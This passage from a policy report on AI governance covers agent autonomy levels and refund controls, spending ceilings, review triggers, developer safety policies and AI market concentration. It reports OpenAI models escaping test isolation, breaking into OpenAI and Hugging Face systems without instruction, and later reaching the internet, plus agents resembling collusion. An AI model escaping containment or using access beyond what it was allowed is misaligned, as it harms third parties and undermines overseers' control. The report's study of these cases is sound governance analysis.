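| Consultant | Handles the claim, asks about doubtful points and prepares the payment | A3 | A checkpoint before every payment, a way to undo changes to records, a tested stop |
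| Approver | Pays up to £50 alone and asks about larger or unusual claims | A3 or A4 | Spending and rate limits, live alerts, a checkpoint only for the larger or unusual claims |
| Observer | Pays every claim it accepts, while employees can only watch or stop it | A4 or A5 | No checkpoints, so tighter permissions and limits, automatic pauses and regular audits |

The biggest change comes when the agent starts paying refunds without approval. An employee can no longer prevent a bad refund, so the retailer depends on limits it set beforehand and on noticing faults quickly. At the observer level, the agent's permissions should exclude anything that would have needed approval.

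The retailer also needs a way to decide when the agent is ready for more autonomy. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, say that an agent should demonstrate reliability before each increase, but their example, a customer-service email agent, is hypothetical. Telukunta and colleagues propose a more definite rule. They judge an agent's decisions against an error budget, a software engineering term for how much failure a team will tolerate in a period. The agent gains autonomy while it stays within the budget and loses autonomy when the budget runs low.

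Suppose the retailer tolerates errors in 1% of refund decisions. At 5,000 decisions a month, the budget is 50 errors. If staff find the 50th error halfway through the month, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

The retailer would have to estimate how many errors the agent makes from a sample. If staff check 250 decisions at random, an agent with exactly 50 errors in the month will produce two or three in the sample on average. In about one month in ten, the sample will contain five or more, and the agent will appear to make errors at at least twice its real rate. An error budget is therefore a sound basis for changing the agent's autonomy only if the retailer checks a large enough sample or combines several months.

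### How much a spending ceiling can prevent

Suppose a software update makes the agent accept every claim, and it starts paying 20 refunds of £50 every minute. If staff take 30 minutes to find the fault and stop the agent, it will have paid out £30,000 in 600 refunds. The £50 checkpoint won't catch any of them, because each refund is within the limit for a single payment.

A daily ceiling of £2,000 would stop the payments after 40 refunds, or two minutes. If the agent pays *n* refunds a minute with an average value of *v*, and staff take *t* minutes to stop it, the loss on that day is at most the smaller of

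*n* × *v* × *t* and *C*,

where *C* is the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the loss depends on how quickly people react. With one, the retailer knows the maximum in advance, whatever the agent does.

That guarantee only holds if the payment system enforces the ceiling, because a malfunctioning agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt. The ceiling also has to cover all the retailer's agents together, since ten agents with separate £2,000 ceilings could lose £20,000 in a day. Because the ceiling resets daily, a fault that used up the whole amount every day for 30 days would cost £60,000, twice as much as the sudden fault with no ceiling. The retailer would need monitoring to catch such a fault sooner.

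If the ceiling is too low, honest customers have to wait. A £2,000 daily ceiling would normally be enough for a retailer that refunds £1,500 a day, but refunds might exceed it in the weeks after Christmas, and employees would have to handle the remaining claims. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, sets a new ceiling before each month's payroll. In its account for IMDA's framework, the ceiling is the total of base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any payment that would exceed it.

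A spending ceiling can't limit harms that don't pass through the payment system. An agent could expose thousands of customers' addresses in one email without issuing any refunds. Terminal 3 addresses this risk separately by giving its payroll agent reference codes instead of salaries and bank details. Similarly, the retailer's payment system could return money to the original card so that the agent never needs the card number.

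A cap on how many customer records the agent may open in an hour would reduce the size of a leak, but leaking even one record can cause serious harm. For example, a customer may be hiding from a violent former partner, and compensation cannot make their address secret again.

A spending ceiling would also fail to catch the opposite fault, in which the agent refuses every claim. The agent would spend nothing, but the retailer would break consumer law each time it refused a valid claim. An alert for a sudden fall in the share of claims the agent accepts would catch this, and the same alert could cover a sudden rise.

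### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework for agents brings most of these controls into one process, which has four parts.

The first is to assess and limit the risks before using an agent. IMDA separates how bad a failure could be from how likely it is. Severity depends on factors such as access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, its exposure to outside systems and the difficulty of the task. The organisation then sets permissions and identities, and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed rules suits some jobs better than an agent does.

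The second part is to make people meaningfully accountable. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. This part also covers checkpoints and checks on the people who approve actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. If reviewers rarely overrule the agent, they may be approving everything, or the agent may be good. A retailer could find out which by occasionally adding a claim it knows to be invalid.

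The third part covers technical controls and processes, from design to daily use. Organisations should test the whole sequence of an agent's actions, then introduce the agent gradually. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave programming agents only to its own staff. It kept the agents away from critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. By May 2026 it was starting to extend them to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

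The fourth part is to help users act responsibly. Customers should know they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training in how the agents commonly fail, and enough practice to keep their own skills.

IMDA's May revision, version 1.5, used feedback that more than 60 companies had given in the four months since the original. It made access controls, human approvals and logging part of the basic description of an agent. It added the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents from outside suppliers as risk factors. It also introduced monitoring of how often reviewers overrule agents and how quickly they respond. New advice covered choosing between fixed technical rules and instructions to the model, and reviewing changes before a small one causes wider problems. IMDA also expanded its warning about lost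 skills, which may leave employees unable to take over when an agent is unavailable.

The revision also covers risks among several agents. Agents can multiply without anyone keeping track of them, misunderstand one another, work toward conflicting goals or settle into behaviour that resembles collusion. Together, they may also behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one. IMDA gives an example of conflict that fits the retailer: a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. Even if both agents passed their own tests, a customer could be promised a refund and then refused it. IMDA therefore recommends testing agents together as well as separately.

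IMDA acknowledges that it is still uncertain how much these risks differ from those of a single agent. Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of the documented agent failures they studied involved more than one level of a system, such as a single agent and the people supervising it. This figure is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because they classified the failures with their own framework, which was designed around the connections between levels.

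The new version also includes case studies from companies and government bodies. These are useful working examples, but they cover procedures more than results. Dayos, a business-software company, reports that replacing its old IT ticketing system with an agent saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but it gives no error rate for the agent.

### Does one level fit a whole agent?

An agent often has different autonomy for different actions, so assigning it a single level can hide those differences. Dayos, for example, scored each type of IT request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely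 cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The remaining 10% include security changes, which the agent doesn't work on.

No single level describes that agent. Calling it an "approver" agent would overstate the supervision of password resets and wrongly suggest that it could make security changes if someone approved them. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) breaks autonomy down further, into the authority to carry out a task, to divide it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and AI work together. A refund agent might have full authority to carry out a refund but none to start one without a customer's request.

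The objection is right about controls, which an organisation should choose for each kind of action. Zheng and colleagues allow for this, since one workflow at ExxonMobil can move to a higher level while the rest of the system stays where it is.

But judging actions one at a time can miss the danger of combining harmless ones. Reading a customer's order is routine, and so is sending an email, but an agent that can do both can send one customer's details to another. ExxonMobil's reviewers found a similar problem when they assessed the capability of the agent that repairs drilling data. Each component was at the third of five capability levels, but together they could pursue a larger goal and reached the fourth.

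Giving the whole agent a single level is still useful for deciding how closely to review it, because examining every action of every agent in the same depth would take far longer. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, uses five levels. Agents at the lowest levels require a quick review, those in the middle require an impact assessment, and those at the highest require a review of the company's wider systems and, where appropriate, testing. MSD won't enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while agents run.

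The retailer could therefore review the refund agent at the level of its most autonomous action, then set controls for each action separately. The agent might read the current customer's order freely, pay up to £50 alone, ask before paying more and have no means of changing bank details. The retailer would revisit both decisions if it gave the agent a new tool. Feng and colleagues take the same approach in proposing autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew its certificate, even if the model and instructions stayed the same.

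## When should AI rules be reviewed, and who should change them?

A review trigger is a date, measurement or event that requires someone to re-examine a rule or control. Without one, an outdated rule tends to stay in place until somebody complains, and the people who benefit from it have no reason to complain. AI laws and company policies use four kinds of trigger: a fixed date, a capability threshold, an incident, and a change in how a system is used.

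### What each trigger catches and misses

A fixed review date catches slow changes that never set off an alarm, such as employees gradually approving more of an agent's work without reading it. The person or body named in the rule must act even if nobody has noticed a problem, and outsiders can easily see whether the review came out on time. But a fixed date misses whatever happens between reviews, and a tight deadline can make the review worse. Anthropic's policy once required tests of its models every three months. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests, and that in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is fair, but the change also doubled the time a new ability could go untested.

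A capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which stricter safeguards come into force, can catch a danger before anyone is hurt. The developer has to act because usually only it can test an unreleased model. A threshold misses abilities nobody thought to test and dangers that come from an agent's permissions.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It is met, for example, if Anthropic observes or expects two years of progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If more computing and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

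In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter briefing, the company also admitted that it had once noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall progress. Counting expected progress gives an earlier warning, but it is hard for outsiders to check what a company expects.

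Incidents reveal failures that nobody predicted. The organisation running the system has to notice and report the failure, and then a board or regulator has to decide whether the rule was bad or someone broke a good one. Reviews triggered by incidents overlook undetected harm and unreported near misses, and they come too late when the damage is permanent. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems when it disclosed the incidents in September.

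A change in use can make an agent more dangerous even if its model and test scores stay the same. If the retailer raises its refund agent's limit from £50 to £500, only the retailer knows, so the retailer must start the review. It should also start one when a supplier updates the model. This trigger can fail when an agent's role grows through many small changes, none of which seems to need a review. Developers apply the same idea to their own systems. Anthropic's policy requires a public risk analysis of any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research if the model poses significantly more risk than those the company has already analysed.

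### The cost of waiting

If an ability doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to METR's latest estimate, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews and 64-fold between reviews held every two years. With reviews every six months, it would grow about 2.8-fold between reviews.

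Rules also fall behind during the delay between a review and the rule it produces. If reviews are yearly and a new rule takes six months to come into force, 18 months separate the previous review from the new rule, and the ability grows about 23-fold in that time. If the delay is a full year, the ability grows 64-fold, the same as with reviews every two years whose rules take effect immediately. Regulators may therefore gain as much by shortening the delay as by reviewing more often.

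An AI that can complete tasks eight times as long is not therefore eight times as dangerous, and the trend toward longer tasks may slow. Frequent reviews also take time from the few people qualified to do them. A sensible compromise is a quick, regular check that leads to a full review only if something important has changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, provides for lighter tests of this kind when the company updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

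### Review duties in current law and policy

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies heavily on fixed dates for review. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and it must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. AI can change a lot between those full reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that within four years, models went from hardly being able to program at all to doing most of the programming at the leading developers.

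The Commission can change the Act's computing threshold much sooner through a delegated act, which amends technical parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Both work mainly by having developers keep their own safety frameworks up to date.

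| Text | Reviews by date | Other triggers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted | Yearly for banned and high-risk lists; every four years for the whole Act | Technical progress that makes the computing threshold outdated | Parliament and governments; the Commission for some technical parts |
| EU code of practice | Developers assess their frameworks every 12 months and consider updating reports on their most capable models every six | Serious incidents; changes that undermine the case for a model's safety | Developers change their own frameworks and record the reasons |
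| California's SB 53 | Developers review their frameworks yearly; from 2027, a state department recommends updates to the law's definitions each year | Critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The legislature changes the law; developers change their frameworks and publish the reasons within 30 days |
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report every three to six months; an outside check of procedure about once a year | Release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly higher risks | The chief executive and a responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them |
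| OpenAI's governance framework | A yearly assessment; six-monthly decisions on updating model reports | Serious incidents; new abilities; new uses that materially raise the risk | The legal team oversees changes, and two boards review important ones |

Developers do most of this reviewing, and much of it concerns documents they wrote. California's department can recommend new definitions but can't adopt them. None of these duties would require the retailer to review its refund agent, because they apply to the companies that build the most capable models and to the officials who oversee them.

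### Anthropic drops a unilateral commitment

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In early versions of its framework, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time.

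Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise the second unilaterally. It argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

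Anthropic has kept a narrower promise to delay development if it has or will soon have a model that meets its AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too.

The argument is weakest on timing. Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a situation that it acknowledges "has not yet arisen". However, older versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, and that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its competitors respond.

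The change mattered within nine months, when Anthropic declared in November that it had met the AI-research threshold. Its policy called for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and a Risk Report reviewed by at least one outside expert, but did not require the company to stop. Anthropic had told investors that it might rewrite the policy again, but on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as current.

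### OpenAI pauses twice and changes its rules

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in July 2026, when the company was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some safeguards had been reduced so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

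On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

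OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the threshold as reasons for the measures the company then took. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and isolated risky work more strictly. It also expanded monitoring from the work it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it covered.

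Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these August upgrades had failed to contain a research model, which exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The wider monitoring may have helped OpenAI catch the model.

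OpenAI set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their isolated environments. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model and another before its public release. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops.

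The 35 seconds begin only once a person or system gives the instruction to halt. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the work. Those two steps could take an hour, about 100 times as long as the halt. The November rules remove this delay in one important case, because the system now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

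OpenAI changed its rules far faster than a legislature could have. It also investigated itself and decided when it was safe to resume. If employees disagree about whether to make an incident public, the company's own advisory group decides. EconoTimes reports that California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from testing environments and asked a court to order safeguards.

Another developer facing similar risks might not have paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its guardrails prevent behaviour that could require such a pause. With no shared trigger for pausing, each company decides for itself what is serious enough to stop work.

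### US bank regulators leave agents out

Banks were reviewing their models long before AI developers had safety frameworks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models. It advised banks to review each model at least once a year and have people independent of its developers test it. This suits a model such as one that estimates the chance that a borrower will default, because the bank can later compare the estimate with what happened.

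US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the revised guidance they issued in April 2026. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An agent that answers customers and moves money doesn't produce a single number to compare with an outcome, so the established tests could give a bank false confidence. Detailed rules might also have become outdated within months.

But the exclusion means that the guidance gives banks the least help with the systems that are changing fastest. Banks have to rely on their general duty to operate safely, and they may struggle to decide how to treat a product in which an agent acts on a traditional credit model's score. Singapore's IMDA instead published its framework for agents early and revised it after four months. US regulators could reduce this problem by setting a date by which they must either cover these systems or explain why they still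 don't.

### The US proposals of autumn 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most capable AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and an ability that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in that time.

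In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a large enough jump in a model's ability would trigger a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before that model could help build the next one, which would guarantee evaluators time to examine it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version internally. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

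The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the leading companies were free to slow down without anyone's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow.

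Anthropic's policy contains an answer to Sacks, which is that a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors. The policy also recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments and that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Amodei adds that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of the measures and that it has given up revenue for safety before.

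The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily than a new one. A mandatory wait burdens the leader more, as long as it applies only to models "much stronger" than the best in the industry. If the comparison is instead with the developer's own previous model, a small company making a big leap to catch up would also have to wait, and the leader would keep its advantage. Whoever defines "much stronger" would therefore have considerable power over competition, which is a good reason not to leave the definition to the companies.

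The president can also veto any bill Congress passes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation, even though many members of the incoming Congress want more regulation.

### Revision can weaken a rule

The main objection to rules that are easy to revise is that companies and governments can loosen them just as easily. Critics point to the EU, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But people affected by high-risk systems have to wait up to 16 months longer for protection,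 and companies that prepared on time gained little from doing so.

The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, so one revision both tightened and relaxed the law. A proposed US law, the SANDBOX Act, would mostly relax regulation by letting companies ask for exemptions from federal rules while they test AI products. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls it an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation.

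AI rules should be open to revision, because companies would outgrow or ignore a rule that nobody could change. The revision process should make it harder to weaken a rule than to strengthen it.

Publishing the reasons for a change is the easiest protection. SB 53 requires this whenever a large developer materially changes its framework, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also preserves the original wording of old safety goals, so readers can check whether the company met a goal or quietly lowered it. One goal, to match outside hackers at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, was due in January 2027, and the company reports completing it in October 2026. But a published reason isn't necessarily a good one, and Anthropic still dropped the commitment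 in its February change, which it explained at length.

Outside review is more useful if the reviewer can examine the decision itself. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Its external reviews of Risk Reports go further. Reviewers see an almost complete version, can't have a financial interest in the company, and publish their disagreements, which can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from acting. Anthropic picks the reviewers, though a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them.

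The strongest protection is to keep an old safeguard in force until a replacement has proved at least as effective. Anthropic similarly promises to maintain or improve its defences against chemical and biological weapons, even if the details change. A legislature could apply the same principle by letting a regulator tighten a safeguard immediately but requiring independent approval and a notice period to loosen one. A sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, does the opposite, because the protection would lapse if the legislature were deadlocked.

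This protection would also keep useless safeguards in place longer. The retailer might find after two years that its £50 checkpoint catches almost nothing and delays thousands of customers. It should be able to remove the checkpoint, but only after testing a substitute alongside it, such as a better alert for unusual claims.

### What aviation and medicines achieved

*Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise rules as knowledge improves and also work to produce that knowledge. Aviation regulation does both. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes the rules. The government must answer each recommendation within 90 days, even if it disagrees. The FAA can also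 order airlines to fix a fault in aircraft already in service.

Flying has become much safer under this system. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so planned revision explains only part of the improvement.

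A review can also fail when a clear warning triggers it but the regulator responds too weakly. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual within days but let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

Drug regulation offers a better model for timing reviews. The EU has traditionally required safety reports on a new drug every six months for its first two years on sale, yearly for the next two and every three years after that, so reviews are most frequent when regulators know least about the drug. An organisation could similarly review an agent every month after launch, then less often as evidence builds up. But the schedule would have to restart with each major new model or permission, because an agent can change in ways that a drug can't.

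Regulators also find it hard to withdraw a product once people are using it. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. AI developers could cause similar delays if regulators let them release systems early in exchange for later evidence and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

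These methods are hard to transfer to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports structured safety arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, but warns that the same rigour is hard to reach because each new level of AI ability adds complexity. Separating the investigator from the rule-maker, as aviation does, doesn't require that rigour. An independent body with access to OpenAI's logs could have examined the July and September escapes, published its findings and recommended changes to every developer. A regulator could then have decided which changes to require.

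## How few companies does the use of AI depend on?

One company designs most AI chips and another manufactures most of them. Three companies dominate cloud computing, and three developers receive most of what businesses spend on access to models. Analysts have measured this concentration in different years and by different methods, so their percentages are better for judging each layer of the supply chain on its own than for ranking the layers precisely.

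### Chips and their manufacture

Chips are the most concentrated layer. The market research company IoT Analytics estimated that in 2024 Nvidia had 92% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. That figure excludes chips that cloud companies design for their own use, such as Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower.

Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, as well as AMD's and Google's AI chips. TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at 7%. These figures include chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs is probably higher. A cloud company that replaced Nvidia's chips with its own design would usually still depend on TSMC. TSMC in turn depends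 on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits.

### Cloud computing

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports a newer Synergy figure of 67%.

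Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025) reports a different analyst estimate from late 2025, which puts the three companies' combined share at 66% and Amazon's at 32%, compared with Synergy's 29% for Amazon. Both estimates cover every use of the cloud, including websites and ordinary storage. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, consider the narrower market for renting basic computing, known as infrastructure as a service, more relevant to AI. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, puts the three companies' share of that market at nearly 75%.

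They attribute this dominance partly to high fixed costs, which favour large companies, and partly to how the companies charge. The three big cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, and these exit fees exceed both the cost of the transfer and smaller competitors' fees. They also sell bundles of services that work together, often at a discount, which gives customers another reason to stay.

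The leaders' relative positions do change. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Google gained three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon lost three. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies for the first time, so at least one leading model developer now also sells infrastructure.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

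According to a widely repeated figure, three developers receive 88% of business spending on access to models. The figure comes from *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025, Menlo and a research company surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US businesses. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work used each model. Menlo gave more weight to businesses that used AI on a larger scale, then checked the results against published company finances where it could.

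The result was 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Meta's Llama models, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers shared the other 12%. The estimate covers only access through an API, the connection that lets a company's software send requests to a model, so it leaves out chatbot subscriptions.

Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Dataconomy describes Menlo as a major investor that led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined a later one worth $3.5 billion. Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI and ranks the companies very differently. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56%.

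Each firm's survey therefore ranks one of that firm's own investments first. The surveys had different respondents, so this may not be bias, but neither reliably shows who leads. In both, a few developers take most of the money, and neither investor has an obvious reason to exaggerate that.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The combined share of the top three says nothing about how the three divide it. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, which is the sum of every company's squared percentage share:

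*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and 100 equal companies score 100. On Menlo's figures, the three largest model developers contribute

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

The index is between 2,770 and 2,914, because the remaining 12% would add almost nothing if hundreds of companies shared it and 144 if one company held it all. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Andreessen Horowitz's figures also put the market above that threshold, because OpenAI's 56% share alone contributes 3,136.

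Three companies with equal shares totaling 88% would score about 2,580. If one had 80% and the other two had 4% each, the score would be over 6,400, although the combined share would be the same.

| Market | Date | What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs | 2024 | Sales | Nvidia 92% | At least 8,460 |
| Contract chipmaking | April–June 2025 | Manufacturers' revenue | TSMC 70%, Samsung 7% | At least 4,950 |
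| Model access for US businesses | November 2025 | Estimated spending, from a survey | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide | July–September 2025 | Business spending | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | At least 1,410 |

The other cloud providers are much smaller than the top three and would add little to the index, so on Synergy's figures the market does not count as highly concentrated. But if three companies hold 75% of the narrower market for basic computing, the index for that market is at least 1,875, even if their shares are equal. Whether the cloud counts as highly concentrated therefore depends on which market the analyst measures.

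### The software that connects models to other systems

Software usually sits between the model and the refund agent, where it sends each request to a model, finds the right documents and connects the agent to its tools. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $1.5 billion on this layer in 2025, about 4% of the $37 billion they spent on generative AI. They also find that established companies such as Databricks and MongoDB hold 56% of the wider infrastructure market, with start-ups holding the rest. That split doesn't show how many suppliers a buyer could choose from.

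Market share is a particularly poor guide to dependence here because much of the software is free. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools that any company can use for free. A free programming library may have no revenue, and so no market share, yet a fault in it could affect every product that contains it.

### What UK financial firms reported

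On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey that measures both autonomy and dependence in UK finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, including the detailed questions on agents.

Agents are common in these firms but have little freedom. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report several kinds of use:

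- 80% had agents that support people's decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules.
- 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The 2% represents about two firms, so one different answer would have changed it by a percentage point. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

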